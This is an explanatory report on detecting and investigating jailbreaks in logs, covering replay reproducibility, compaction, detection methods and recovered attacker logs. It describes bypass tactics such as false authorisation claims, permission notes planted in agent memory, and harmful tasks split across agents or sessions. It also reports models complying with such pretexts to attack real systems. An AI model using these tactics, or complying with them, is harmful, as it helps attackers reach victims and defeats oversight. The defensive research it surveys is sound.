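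The cause was the server's load. A server handles requests in batches, and the batch size affects the order in which its chips add numbers. Computers round after each step, so the order can change the result. For example, a computer that adds 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracts 10²⁰ gets 0, because the 0.1 is lost in rounding, but it gets 0.1 if it subtracts first. Such differences are usually tiny, but they can change which of two almost equally likely tokens the model picks, and everything after that token may then differ. For a prompt close to the refusal boundary, one of those tokens could begin a refusal and the other an answer.

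Thinking Machines Lab rewrote the calculations so that batch size no longer affected the answers, and all 1,000 came out the same. In a separate speed test, the rewritten version took 42 seconds to do work that normally took 26. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a similar mode for people who run a model on their own servers. A shop that uses a provider's model over the internet generally can't turn on such a mode, and even with it on, results can vary between chips or software versions.

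A silent model update is a bigger problem because the replay then tests a different system. OpenAI lists some models under dated names, such as gpt-5.5-2026-04-23, and others under undated ones, such as gpt-6-astra. An investigator can't tell from an undated name alone whether the provider has changed the model since the logged conversation. OpenTelemetry has separate fields for the model a business requested and the model that answered, which helps if the provider reports the exact version.

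A log needs to record filter versions because filters can change while the model's name stays the same. For example, anyone who replayed a July biology conversation with Claude Fable 5 in September was testing it against a classifier that Anthropic had retrained in August. Without the filter versions, a refusal in September could mean that the new filter works or that the same prompt would usually have failed in July too.

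### How many repeats are enough?

One clear success shows that a logged jailbreak still works, but it is much harder to show that it no longer does. Five refusals in a row rule out, with 95% confidence, only success rates above about 45%, by the same calculation as for repeated probes. Ten refusals lower that limit to 26%, and 30 lower it to just under 10%.

Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, reports lower numbers but was studying a different question. Larsen sent 876 harmful requests to four fairly small open models, 20 times each, at four temperatures. Depending on the model, between 18% and 28% of the requests got different verdicts in different runs. Even at temperature zero, 5% to 12% of the requests got different verdicts, partly because the grader was inconsistent. For one of the models, a single run agreed with the overall verdict 98.7% of the time at temperature zero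 and 90.3% at the highest temperature. Larsen recommends one run at temperature zero, three at low temperatures, more at higher ones, and ten when mixing temperatures.

These repeats are meant to find the model's usual response. A jailbreak that works two times in ten would usually get a refusal but would still be a serious problem. Larsen also used harmful requests without any jailbreak technique, and the models refused most of them consistently. A logged jailbreak has already worked at least once, so it is probably closer to the boundary between refusal and compliance and needs more repeats.

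The grader adds its own uncertainty. Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026), in *The Great Pretender*, counted a jailbreak as successful only if it passed every one of several gradings. Going from one grading to ten lowered the measured success rates by 12 to 24 percentage points. The drop disappeared when they removed the randomness from the grader, so the grader had caused it. They recommend more than five gradings, which is sensible for measuring an attack reliably. But a team deciding whether a vulnerability is fixed shouldn't require ten successes out of ten, since an attacker may need only one.

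*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) reports that repeating unchanged requests had an apparent success rate of 100% when the answers were checked only for the usual refusal phrases. The rate was 50% when a language model graded the content of the answers. A replay record should therefore include the grader and its settings along with the answers.

### Why failed attempts belong in the log

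Staff usually notice a jailbreak because it worked, but it may have worked only once in 200 tries, so the log must also contain the 199 failures. Without them, staff who replay the jailbreak five times and get five refusals could mistake this for good evidence that the problem has been fixed. At a success rate of 1 in 200, they should expect five refusals even if nothing has changed.

Some attacks involve many failed attempts. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of one prompt, hoping that one will work. The company cites this as a reason to temporarily keep all prompts and outputs from its most capable models, so that it can analyse them together. Investigators can also use the failed variations to see which changes brought a request closer to getting an answer, as the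 attacker could.

### Long sessions and missing context

An agent is a model that carries out a task in many steps, using tools, sometimes for hours. Its records can become longer than the model's context window, which is the amount of text the model can take in at once. The software then usually performs compaction: it has the model summarise its work so far, discards the older text and continues from the summary.

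Summaries often lose rules. In an example from *Lost in Context Compaction* (2026), a user sets a condition on how an agent should handle emails, but the summary omits it and describes the task as deleting promotional and spam messages. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on programming tasks with three rules against cheating. On average, the first summary omitted about one rule and the tenth omitted about two. In real users' sessions, summaries dropped instructions about how to work and what to leave alone around six times as often as descriptions of what to build.

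An agent that breaks a rule after compaction may therefore look jailbroken when nobody attacked it. To tell the difference, an investigator needs both the original conversation and the summary that replaced it. *Beyond Compaction* (2026) points out that a summary's errors can't be detected from the compacted text alone. An attacker's instruction may also survive in a summary or a saved memory without any sign of who wrote it. Shah and Kathrotia cite tests in which this loss of source information gave memories undue authority in 48 of 49 combinations of memory system and model.

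Software can save the full history to a file before each compaction, as Salle and colleagues did in one version of their experiment. This barely changed the scores of the two models with the largest context windows and lowered a third model's. Developers therefore have little reason to save the history for performance, but it would still be valuable to an investigator. Shah and Kathrotia recommend recording where the full transcript is stored, along with a list of the user's rules that each summary kept or dropped.

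The cause may also be in a different session. Shah and Kathrotia describe an experiment in which a web agent read a manipulated product page, saved the hidden instructions to its memory and later recalled them on other websites. A log of the later session would contain the memory but not the page. They argue that the log of the original session should be kept for as long as any memory drawn from it.

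In a few cases, even a complete record of the text is not enough to reconstruct a jailbreak. Servers store some calculations from earlier text to save time, and these can remain after the software has cancelled a step and removed its text. Shah and Kathrotia report that these remaining calculations changed a protected decision in 25 of 63 cases tested on open models, even though the request did not contain the cancelled text. Clearing and rebuilding the stored calculations fixed every case. Shah and Kathrotia expect the problem mainly on servers that keep a session's state from one turn to the next.

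Logs also often lack the model's reasoning text. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, but a provider may send the business only a summary of it, or nothing. Agent software may also delete old reasoning to save space. When Salle and colleagues removed old reasoning before compaction, GPT-5.4's score on reproducing research papers fell from 0.59 to 0.43, while Claude Opus 4.6's did not fall. So for some models, a replay without the original reasoning may go differently from the original session.

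### The provider, the business and the user's computer

The model's provider, the business that builds on the model and the user may each have part of the record. OpenAI's abuse monitoring logs may contain prompts, responses and information derived from them, such as classifier outputs. A provider can also compare attacks on many businesses. But it may not know which of a business's customers sent a message unless the business passes on an identifier, and it can't see what the business did with the answer. OpenAI notes that if the model sends data to an outside company's tools, that company's retention policy applies.

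The shop knows which customer was logged in, which documents its software retrieved, and whether a leaked code led to a discounted order. It usually doesn't have the provider's classifier scores, blocked drafts, or filter version.

Programming agents often run on the user's own computer. The full transcript, the files the agent changed and the commands it ran may exist only there. These may be the best evidence available when the user is the victim of a hidden instruction, but a user who is the attacker can delete them. An attacker who practises on a downloaded model leaves no record with any provider until they use the finished jailbreak on that provider's model.

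To combine these records, investigators need identifiers that appear in more than one of them, such as the response identifier that OpenTelemetry recommends logging. Matching by time alone is unreliable on a busy service, especially if the clocks are out of sync.

### Tamper-evident records

An attacker, an employee or an agent with access to the files might alter a log to hide what happened. Tamper-evident storage makes such changes detectable. A common method is to store in each record a hash of the record before it, which is a short fingerprint calculated from the record's text. If someone changes turn 3 of the newsletter conversation, its hash no longer matches the one stored in turn 4.

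Someone who controls the whole store could change turn 3 and recalculate every later hash. A copy of the latest hash, kept somewhere that person can't reach, would expose the change. Shah and Kathrotia keep the records where the agent can't modify them, but their design doesn't protect against an operator who can rewrite the store. In their test on 240 agent runs with deliberately introduced faults, the design caught violations that logs of tool use alone missed. The checks that didn't need a language model took microseconds.

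Reading a log can also be abuse, since prompts may contain private information. Anthropic records each time its staff open a retained conversation, and the staff can't suppress or modify these records.

A hash can confirm whether a surviving copy of a text is genuine, but it can't restore deleted text or reveal an event that the software never recorded. Shah and Kathrotia list two attacks that keep events out of the log and that their design doesn't solve: an attacker can steer an agent into acting through a channel that nobody logs, or flood the system with so many events that it fails to record some of them.

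## How are jailbreaks found among millions of logged conversations?

Few users ever try to jailbreak a chatbot, so jailbreaks are very rare in its logs. Because they are so rare, even an accurate detector produces mostly false alarms.

Suppose a company has stored 10 million conversations, and 100 of them contain a successful jailbreak. Its detector catches 95% of jailbreaks and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless conversations. It would flag 95 jailbreaks and about 10,000 harmless conversations, so fewer than 1% of the flagged conversations would contain a jailbreak. At two minutes per conversation, one person would need more than eight working weeks to read them all.

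This is the base-rate problem. Raising the detection rate to 100% would add five true alarms but remove no false ones. Cutting the false-positive rate to 0.01% would leave about 1,000 false alarms, and nearly 9% of all alarms would then be real. Investigators therefore gain most from information that helps them rule out harmless conversations, such as the model's answer or the account's other messages.

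### Stronger classifiers

Two-stage filtering also works on stored conversations. A fast classifier flags some of them, and a slower one rechecks those offline. If the slower one also catches 95% of the jailbreaks that reach it and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless conversations, about 90 jailbreaks and 100 harmless conversations would remain, which one person could read in a day.

That estimate is probably too optimistic. The harmless conversations that the fast classifier flagged are the ones that look most like jailbreaks, such as a novelist's dialogue between two poisoners. If the company trained both classifiers on similar examples, they will often make the same mistakes.

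Classifiers also do best on attacks that resemble their training data. In *Machine Learning for Detection and Analysis of Novel LLM Jailbreaks*, Hawkins, Pramar and colleagues (2025) trained a version of BERT, an older and much smaller language model, to tell jailbreak prompts from ordinary ones. It missed 1.7% of jailbreaks when the training data included every type. The researchers then removed one type at a time from the training data and tested the classifier on that type.

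The results depended on how unusual the missing type was. The classifier still caught every prompt that told the model to behave as a superior model, because the training data included similar tricks. It missed 8% of the prompts that gave the model an ethical reason to break its rules, which was the type least like the others. The 8% figure is rough because the researchers had labelled only ten such prompts by hand and used another classifier to find the rest. Still, the weakness is a problem for log analysis, because developers searching logs most want to find new kinds of jailbreak.

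Real conversations can be harder to classify than collections of known jailbreaks. In *Detecting Jailbreak Attempts in Clinical Training LLMs Through Automated Linguistic Feature Extraction*, Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026) studied 158 conversations from 2-Sigma, a platform where medical students practise on simulated patients. Their broad definition of "jailbreak" included unprofessional or off-topic messages that steered the model away from its task. Their system scored each message for professionalism, medical relevance, ethical behaviour and distraction, and a classifier combined the scores.

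The most accurate version flagged 67 of 281 messages from conversations it had not trained on. Annotators had labeled 50 of those as jailbreak attempts, and it missed another 11. The 17 false alarms came from 220 ordinary messages, a false-positive rate of nearly 8%. That rate may be good enough for a teacher with a few hundred messages to check, but it would produce more than 770,000 false alarms among 10 million ordinary messages.

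### Keeping a classifier up to date

Jailbreaks change as developers block old ones and users share new ones. *JailbreaksOverTime* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025) measured how quickly a jailbreak classifier becomes outdated and whether it can adapt without people labelling new examples.

The researchers assembled 19,650 harmless prompts and about 3,900 jailbreaks, dated from February to December 2023. The harmless prompts came from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. The jailbreaks are a less direct record of what people sent. The researchers sampled 3,000 of them, ten for each day, from 76 prompts on JailbreakChat, a website where people posted jailbreaks and voted on them. Prompts that were popular or quickly gaining votes were more likely to be selected. Most of the other 900 came from forums and prompt-sharing sites. Nearly all the jailbreaks lacked a harmful request,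 so the researchers added one to each.

The miss rate of a classifier trained on the first month's prompts rose from 0.2% to 5.5% over the following nine months. Piet and colleagues then tried self-training. Each week, they used the current classifier to label that week's prompts, added those prompts to the training data as if every label were correct, and trained a new classifier.

Over the whole period, weekly self-training cut the share of missed jailbreaks from about 4% to 0.3%, at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. It did as well as weekly retraining on correct labels, which a company would have to pay people to produce by reading every prompt. Self-training worked because popular jailbreaks changed gradually, so each week's classifier could still recognise most of the following week's versions, and the next classifier could learn from whatever was new in them.

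Self-training worked less well when the researchers started with one week of human labels instead of a month. The classifier could no longer reach a false-positive rate of 0.1%. At 0.3%, it missed 2.7% of jailbreaks with weekly retraining and 4.4% with monthly retraining, compared with 4.5% for a classifier that was never retrained. The researchers also tried to save computation by retraining on only the half of the data that the classifier was least sure about, but this worked no better than not retraining.

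If the classifier labels a completely new jailbreak harmless, self-training could teach the next version the same mistake. An attacker might cause this deliberately by sending many prompts that the classifier misses. Piet and colleagues assumed that attackers didn't know about the detector, and they left out attacks that take several messages.

The test data contained about one jailbreak for every five harmless prompts. In the company's 10 million conversations, a classifier with a 0.1% false-positive rate would flag about 10,000 harmless conversations and at most 100 real jailbreaks. Retraining the classifier on those labels might teach it to repeat its mistakes.

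### Testing whether a logged prompt is a jailbreak

Piet and colleagues built another detector, active monitoring, for attacks that look nothing like the training data. Software replays a prompt that got a harmful answer, changing the request but keeping the rest. If the prompt also gets harmful answers to unrelated requests, it is probably a universal jailbreak.

A filter that takes little compute first discards every conversation in which the model's answer was harmless. A language model then separates the harmful request in each remaining prompt from the text around it. It did this correctly 95% of the time. The detector inserts ten other harmful requests into that text, one at a time, and sends each resulting prompt to a small model that normally refuses all ten requests. These requests cover different kinds of harm, such as violence and self-harm. If the small model's answers contain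 at least five kinds of harm, the detector reports a jailbreak.

Counting kinds of harm prevents the common error of treating a prompt that works for only one request as a general jailbreak. Some long prompts make the model answer the original question whatever request the software inserts. All ten answers would then be harmful, but they would all contain the same kind of harm, so the detector would correctly not count the prompt as a general jailbreak.

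Active monitoring wrongly flagged 1% of harmless prompts. It caught 95.9% of the jailbreaks that had produced a harmful answer, but only 81.5% of all attempts, because the filter discards attempts that fail. The self-trained classifier did better on the dated prompts but much worse on two kinds of attack that were new to both methods, generated by AutoDAN and GCG, programs that search for jailbreaks automatically.

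| Measure | Self-trained classifier | Active monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks missed in the main dataset, at 1% false positives | 0.2% | 4.1% of those with a harmful answer, 18.5% of all attempts |
| Successful AutoDAN attacks caught | 10% | 51% |
| Successful GCG attacks caught | 14% | 79% |

Most of the attacks that active monitoring missed contained strings of nonsense, which the language model failed to separate from the request. The method also misses jailbreaks written for a single request, since they stop working when the request changes. Some of its false alarms came from harmful requests that the small model answered without a jailbreak, and others from harmless prompts with words such as "wound" or "abuse".

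A false-positive rate of 1% would mean 100,000 false alarms in 10 million conversations. Piet and colleagues therefore suggest using active monitoring to show analysts possible new attacks, and doubt that its labels are accurate enough to retrain a classifier automatically. The garden shop would have to replace the first filter, because a general filter for harmful answers would discard a newsletter containing a discount code, which isn't violent or abusive.

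### Grouping similar conversations

An investigator who doesn't know what a new jailbreak looks like can start by grouping similar conversations. Clustering software turns each conversation into a list of numbers, with similar texts getting similar numbers, and then groups conversations whose numbers are close together. If 400 people have copied the same jailbreak from a forum, their prompts share a long introduction and probably end up in one group. The investigator can then read five of them instead of all 400 to learn what these users were doing.

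JailbreakHunter, a 2024 research tool, combined this kind of search with visual displays. An analyst could start with a map of many conversations, look for ones that resembled known jailbreaks, and then read a single conversation message by message. The analyst still had to recognise the jailbreak. A person can notice a trick that no classifier has learned to detect, but can't inspect every part of a map with millions of points.

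Clustering works poorly for jailbreaks that only one person has used. The software groups texts by overall content, so it would probably put the message that extracted FERN15 among thousands of ordinary requests for help with newsletters. Smaller groups might separate it, but the analyst would then have many more groups to read.

Privacy rules can also hide rare attacks. Clio, a tool Anthropic uses to study how people use Claude, summarises broad patterns without letting employees read the conversations. Anthropic's *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data* explains that the tool sets minimum group sizes so that its results don't reveal information about individuals or small groups. This protects people with unusual medical problems, for example, but it also keeps unusual jailbreaks out of the results.

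### When every message looks harmless

To catch jailbreaks that take several messages, a monitor should follow the whole conversation. In *Breaking the Assumptions*, Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026) tested such a monitor on 6,000 four-turn conversations with six open models. The attacks split a harmful goal over the four turns, and 2,526 of the conversations ended in a jailbreak.

The monitor raised 829 alarms, of which 306 were correct and 523 were false, and it missed 2,220 jailbreaks. It flagged about 12% of the conversations that ended in a jailbreak and 15% of those that didn't, so flagged conversations were slightly less likely than unflagged ones to end in a jailbreak.

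A company that judged its models by their alarm rates would also have misjudged which was more vulnerable. Attackers succeeded in 75.7% of conversations with DeepSeek-r1, but the monitor flagged only 12.7%. With Gemma 4, attackers succeeded in 21% of conversations and the monitor flagged 26.8%.

The monitor used a method called CUSUM, short for "cumulative sum", which keeps a running total of suspicion. Each turn gets a score that is positive if it looks like part of an attack and negative if it looks ordinary. The monitor adds the score to the total but never lets the total fall below zero:

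new total = max(0, old total + score of this turn)

The method raises an alarm when the total score reaches a threshold. With a threshold of 3, an attack whose turns score 1, 1.5 and 2 would bring the total to 1, then 2.5, then 4.5, setting off an alarm on the third turn. This rule is provably good at detecting a change quickly, as long as scores are positive on average once an attack begins.

In the shop's newsletter conversation, the customer asked the assistant to correct some spelling, write numbers as words, and finish a draft. Those requests might score −0.5, −0.3 and 0.2. The total would stay at zero for two turns and end at 0.2, far below the threshold. Adding up harmless-looking scores gives a harmless-looking total, because the evidence is in how the messages fit together, which the scores don't measure. Pratap and colleagues add that by the time the whole conversation looks suspicious,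 the model has often already given the harmful answer.

The scores barely distinguished attacks from other conversations, so lowering the threshold would have added false alarms along with any extra detections.

The monitor's designers had reported a success rate of 93% on another set of multi-turn attacks. Pratap and colleagues think the individual steps in those attacks were more suspicious. They also had to choose the CUSUM rule themselves, because the published design didn't include a method for combining scores. Half of their tests used a simple keyword scorer and half used a language model, but they reported only the combined results, so the language model may have done better than the total suggests.

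The same audit tested five defences that examine one prompt at a time, using 100 jailbreak prompts, most of them from public sources. With no defence, the jailbreaks succeeded 13.3% of the time on average. The averages for the five defences ranged from 10.7% to 16%. One defence was a filter that looked for improbable strings of text, which often appear in automated attacks. It flagged none of its 3,000 tests, although 346 of them ended in a jailbreak. Searching a log for such strings would also have missed all 346, because people had written those prompts in fluent English.

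### Checking conversations against written rules

A developer can instead write down which combinations of events should raise an alarm. *SpecGuard* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) does this with 15 simple facts about a conversation and ten rules for combining them. The facts include whether the user has stated a harmful aim, whether the user has asked the model to continue, whether the reply contains step-by-step detail, and whether the reply is an effective refusal.

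Four rules apply to a single exchange, and six connect one exchange to the next. The rules are written in temporal logic, a mathematical notation for the order of events. One of them has this form:

F(aim ∧ X(continue ∧ help))

F means "at some point", X means "in the next exchange", and ∧ means "and". "Help" stands for a reply that gives substantial, specific assistance and isn't a refusal. The rule is broken if the user states a harmful aim and, in the next exchange, asks the model to continue and gets such help. The rule connects a message such as "go on", which looks harmless by itself, to what came before. Separate facts record aims from earlier in the conversation, so an attacker can't evade the rule by waiting a few turns.

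Every rule requires evidence from the model's reply, so a user who asks for something dangerous and gets a refusal doesn't trigger an alarm. This avoids many false positives, but the alarms also miss an attacker's failed attempts, which investigators often need.

SpecGuard can check replies before users see them or search stored conversations later. Each alarm lists the rule, the exchanges involved and the words that matched. A reviewer can then go straight to the relevant lines, which might cut review time from two minutes per conversation to 20 seconds, though it doesn't reduce the number of false alarms.

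Li and colleagues tested the system on 10,075 conversations from three collections, two in English and one in Chinese. It caught between 90.7% and 98.4% of the attacks, with false-positive rates from 2.8% to 10.7%. On one English collection, adding the six rules that connect exchanges produced 172 more correct alarms and 14 more false ones. The system also outperformed four existing classifiers, but the researchers had those classifiers judge each exchange separately, which put them at a disadvantage on attacks that span several exchanges.

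More than half of the test conversations were attacks. At the same false-positive rates, 10 million harmless conversations would produce between 280,000 and more than a million false alarms. Speed is less of an obstacle, since the system checked nearly 15 conversations a second on an Apple M4 chip. At that rate, it could check 10 million in about eight days.

SpecGuard's weakest step is extracting facts from the text of a conversation, which it does with fixed text-matching rules, 52 of them for the basic evidence. If an attacker states a harmful aim in words that none of these rules match, the system doesn't record the aim, and any rule that depends on it can't apply. Li and colleagues proved that the software applies its rules correctly to the facts it is given, but the proof doesn't cover whether those facts are right. SpecGuard also examines one conversation at a time, so an attacker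 can avoid the rules that connect exchanges by starting a new chat for each question.

### Looking at an account's history

Image-recognition researchers had already faced attackers who learn from many separate requests. Someone can alter a photograph of a dog so slightly that people see no difference but the software labels it a cat. An attacker who can't inspect the software has to send it many versions of the photograph and use the resulting labels to find its decision boundary, the point at which the label changes from "dog" to "cat".

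In *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019) argued that this search is easier to recognise than the finished image. Their detector stored each user's recent images and compared every new image with the 50 most similar stored ones. It flagged the user if the average difference fell below a threshold, which they set so that the detector would flag 0.1% of ordinary images.

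In tests, two standard attacks always succeeded eventually. One took about 14,700 queries on average and set off the detector 288 times, while the other took about 325,000 queries and set it off 6,377 times. If the service closes an account after each detection, the attacker has to open hundreds or thousands of accounts to produce one altered photograph.

The researchers then tried to evade their detector by changing each image's brightness, position or other features before sending it. Successful versions of this attack still triggered at least 100 detections on average. The detector can't catch an attacker who develops the attack privately on a similar model and sends only the finished image.

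Harmless users also send similar queries. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) gives the example of stills from a security camera, which may show the same empty corridor thousands of times. A business that fills in the same text template for every customer would cause the same problem. Loosening the similarity threshold catches more attackers but also flags more of these harmless users. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2023) derives upper limits on how many attacks such detectors can catch for a given rate of false alarms.

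Another image-recognition method ignores similarity and looks for accounts that send many images close to the decision boundary, where the software's two best guesses are almost equally likely. A company with a language model could similarly look for accounts whose requests repeatedly score just above or below the blocking threshold. The scores would still cluster around that threshold even if the attacker completely changed the wording between attempts.

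This kind of search over many requests is called cross-request detection. Anthropic wants to use it to find large campaigns, such as state-sponsored espionage or data extortion, as well as repeated attempts at one jailbreak. The company says that these campaigns become visible only when its classifiers can analyze many requests together.

### Counting flags for each account

Cross-request detection also helps with the base-rate problem. Suppose a classifier wrongly flags 0.1% of ordinary requests, and an account sends 300 of them. The expected number of false flags is 300 × 0.001 = 0.3, and about a quarter of such accounts would get at least one. A single flag is therefore weak evidence of a jailbreak attempt, but 40 flags on one account are far more than false flags alone would be expected to produce.

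Far fewer than 40 flags would be enough. If the flags are independent, only about one ordinary account in 65,000 would get five or more. Suppose 10 million ordinary requests came from about 33,000 accounts that sent 300 each. Staff would have about 10,000 flags to read if they reviewed every one, but if they reviewed only accounts with at least five flags, they would probably have no ordinary accounts to review.

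This works only when an attacker gets several flags. If 100 people each copy a jailbreak from a forum and use it once, each account gets at most one flag from it, and thousands of innocent accounts also have one flag. Clustering is more useful for that kind of attack.

The calculation also wrongly assumes that one false flag doesn't make another more likely and that every ordinary user has the same 0.1% chance of a flag on each request. A security researcher may spend all day asking about malware. If the classifier wrongly flags 13% of the researcher's requests, 300 requests will produce about 39 flags, almost as many as the suspicious account had. Toxicologists, crime writers and people who moderate abusive comments could have the same problem. So could a harmless program that sends one wrongly flagged template 40 times.

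When a program sends many near-identical requests, counting them as one would help. Comparing security researchers with each other would also help, if the company knows who they are. Even then, a high count is a better reason to read an account's conversations than to ban the account automatically.

Heavy use can also raise the number of flagged requests. At a rate of one false flag per 1,000 requests, an ordinary business that sends 40,000 should expect about 40. The model's provider could instead use the share of requests that are flagged, but an attacker can lower that share by adding harmless requests.

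Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, tested a defence against this kind of padding. They studied decomposition attacks, in which someone splits a harmful task into questions that each look innocent and then combines the answers. They cite the person who blew up a vehicle outside a Las Vegas hotel in January 2025 after asking ChatGPT about things like the speed of ammunition and whether fireworks were legal in Arizona.

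A monitor that reads only a user's latest requests misses suspicious ones if the attacker follows them with enough harmless ones. Brown and colleagues instead kept the 30 most suspicious prompts from each user's whole history and had a language model judge them together.

AUC is the chance that a detector ranks a random harmful case above a random harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. With the larger of two models, judging prompts one at a time gave an AUC of 0.71, and judging each user's 30 most suspicious prompts together raised it to 0.86. The smaller model improved only from 0.76 to 0.79, so much of the benefit seems to depend on the model's ability to work out what the prompts have in common. Padding still raised the number of false alarms considerably, and the method requires knowing which prompts came from the same person.

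### Attackers with several accounts

An attacker with 40 accounts can spread an attack across them so that each is flagged only once. To find such an attacker, the company has to connect requests without relying on account names. *TwinGate* (2026) describes a system for traffic that has no account identifiers and where the pieces of an attack are mixed in with requests from many unrelated users. The system compares each new request with earlier ones that seem to have the same purpose, so a suspicious request can affect how it treats a later one.

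But similar requests may come from unrelated people, and the shop's logs could be identical whether or not they do. Suppose the shop forms its discount codes from the name of a plant and the size of the discount. One account asks which plant is in this month's promotion, and another asks how large the discount is. Someone who controls both accounts can now work out the code FERN15, but if the accounts belong to two strangers, neither has learned it.

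Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026) proved more generally, in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*, that if people combine the answers somewhere the company can't observe, no analysis of the requests alone can establish whether a group of accounts belongs to one attacker or to several independent users. Better classifiers and summaries of the requests don't help, because they add no information about who received the answers. Timing or similar wording may suggest a connection, but unrelated users can share those too.

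The researchers tested ten real-time defences on 91 harmful tasks that an attacker could split into innocent-looking parts. They collected 11,393 harmless requests for the same kinds of help and allowed each defence to block at most 1% of them and 0.5% of unrelated traffic. Every defence, including one that was given exact information about which part of a task each request would provide, either exceeded these limits or failed to stop the attacks.

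The attackers did much better when they could learn from refusals. In one test, an attacker that adapted to which requests the system blocked succeeded 99.4% of the time, compared with 47.2% for one with a fixed approach. Offline monitoring reveals less to attackers, who get an answer either way and don't know whether they have raised suspicion. A ban still reveals something, so Chen and colleagues suggest waiting for a random number of further requests before closing an account. The attacker then can't tell which request led to the ban, but gets more answers in the meantime.

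Sun and colleagues conclude that a company needs more than the requests themselves, such as reliable proof of identity or a cost for each new account. The cost per account matters even if the detector stays the same. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, an attacker who lost an account each time they were detected would have needed nearly 300 accounts for the cheaper attack. Getting that many would be a nuisance if an account required only an email address, but a serious expense if each one required a different phone number and credit card.

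## What have real logs shown about how jailbreaks succeed?

Coding assistants such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex save their conversations on the user's computer, so criminals who use them leave prompt logs on their own machines. Cisco Talos, Cisco's security research group, collected such logs and studied how attackers had used the models. Biasini (2026) reports in *Keep going, bro. You’ve got this!* that most of the time the attackers said they were allowed to do the work, and the model complied. The group found no sophisticated encoding or trickery.

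Talos could read the logs because the attackers had accidentally exposed them online, according to Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026). The study doesn't give the number of attackers or the share of requests that the models refused. "Most of the time" is therefore the researchers' judgement from reading the logs, not a measured rate.

### Inside the recovered logs

Some attackers said they owned the system they were attacking, and others said they were working on a bug bounty or competing in a capture-the-flag contest, where people practise hacking on systems built for it. One Chinese-speaking operator repeatedly described the work as a contest, but the targets seemed to be real services, including live surveillance cameras. The assistant carried out more than 4,200 actions for this operator in two long sessions.

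A fraud operator, probably Russian-speaking, avoided having to repeat a claim of permission by saving it in the assistant's memory, a set of notes that carries over into later sessions. According to the notes, all targets had approved the work and the model shouldn't question the operator's intentions.

Other attackers split the work into parts. Hephaestus, a toolkit that ran break-ins without human help, divided each attack among more than a dozen AI agents and 15 written playbooks. No agent had the whole plan, and the operators reportedly used neutral wording instead of hacking terms. They broke into several systems, mainly in Southeast Asia, and Biasini found little or no sign that the models objected. The reported explanation is that safeguards check each request separately, so a small piece of an attack rarely triggers them. Axios adds that some attackers started a new session partway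 through a task for the same reason.

Even when models refused, it often made little difference. *Cybercriminals Bypass AI Safety Controls by Splitting Malicious Tasks* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a novice who used a model to build tools for flooding websites with traffic and eventually controlled nearly 2,000 Android televisions. The model objected only after it had supplied the basic tools. A Spanish-speaking attacker who wanted to find weaknesses in small apps on the messaging service Telegram met resistance earlier and spent a long time trying to argue past it, then switched to an uncensored model, which did the work. The refusals delayed the attacker but didn't protect the apps' users.

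Biasini concludes that the safeguards "did not provide much protection", though the same logs also contain firm refusals. Models often asked one apparent beginner for proof of permission before testing a company's systems, but the user could sometimes get past this by repeating "bug bounty". In another set of 64 sessions, the model refused to run an attack program against a live website without written authorisation. Elsewhere in those sessions, it accepted short claims such as "my own server" and then tried about 1.9 million passwords, none of which worked.

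An attacker's log also doesn't prove that a model helped with the attack. Talos recovered conversations from someone who had secretly installed cryptocurrency-mining software on hundreds of machines, but nothing in them connects the AI to the mining tools. The person had used it to run servers and fix code. Another attacker harvested passwords from vulnerable websites. Talos found that person's standing instructions and finished tools but no conversation, so it's unclear how often the model refused, if it did at all.

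OALABS Research's *Captured Logs Reveal Hackers Using Claude and Codex to Breach Companies* describes logs from a server that an attacker had taken over and was using to attack others. The server's owner copied the attacker's files before cleaning up. VPN Central's *Hackers Used Claude and Codex Agents in Real-World Exploitation and Data Theft*, which seems to cover the same logs, reports that the attacker often gave vague instructions and relied on the AI to plan the steps. Short instructions like these give a detector little text to recognise as a jailbreak.

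### What the AI companies see

An AI company can study an attacker's logs without the attacker exposing them by accident, but only if it notices the attacker. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, ranging from fake news networks to weapons programmes. Anthropic chose its "most notable and novel" cases and says they aren't typical of misuse.

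An Iranian attacker used free accounts to build malware for spying on people in Iran. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests. The safeguards did less well when the attacker broke the project into small, harmless-looking programming jobs and spread them over later sessions. The attacker ended up with a working set of surveillance tools, so a high refusal rate for direct requests is weak evidence that the project as a whole failed.

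This may be consistent with Talos's harsher verdict on safeguards, because an attacker who begins by claiming to have permission is no longer making the openly malicious kind of request that Claude usually refused.

In several of Anthropic's cases, users responded to a refusal by changing the request slightly. The operator of a platform for manipulating Malaysian elections asked for help with a document that Claude identified as political defamation, then negotiated milder wording and kept building the platform. A Russian-speaking propagandist in the Central African Republic used Claude to score radio staff partly on their politics. When Claude objected to the political criteria, the operator gave them neutral names and kept the scoring. Claude also refused to name real people as militants, so the operator attributed the story to anonymous sources.

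Google has seen the same pretexts as Talos. In November 2025, it reported that attackers had posed as security researchers and as students in capture-the-flag contests to get blocked information from its Gemini model. In one case, an attacker asked Gemini to find vulnerabilities on a compromised system, and Gemini declined to give a detailed answer. The attacker then claimed to be in a contest, and Gemini gave information that could help exploit the system. Over the next several weeks, the attacker used the same story when asking Gemini for help with phishing and other attacks, until Google disabled the accounts and other assets involved.

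The attacker in that case had found a reusable pretext by testing one refusal, much as a red-teamer would.

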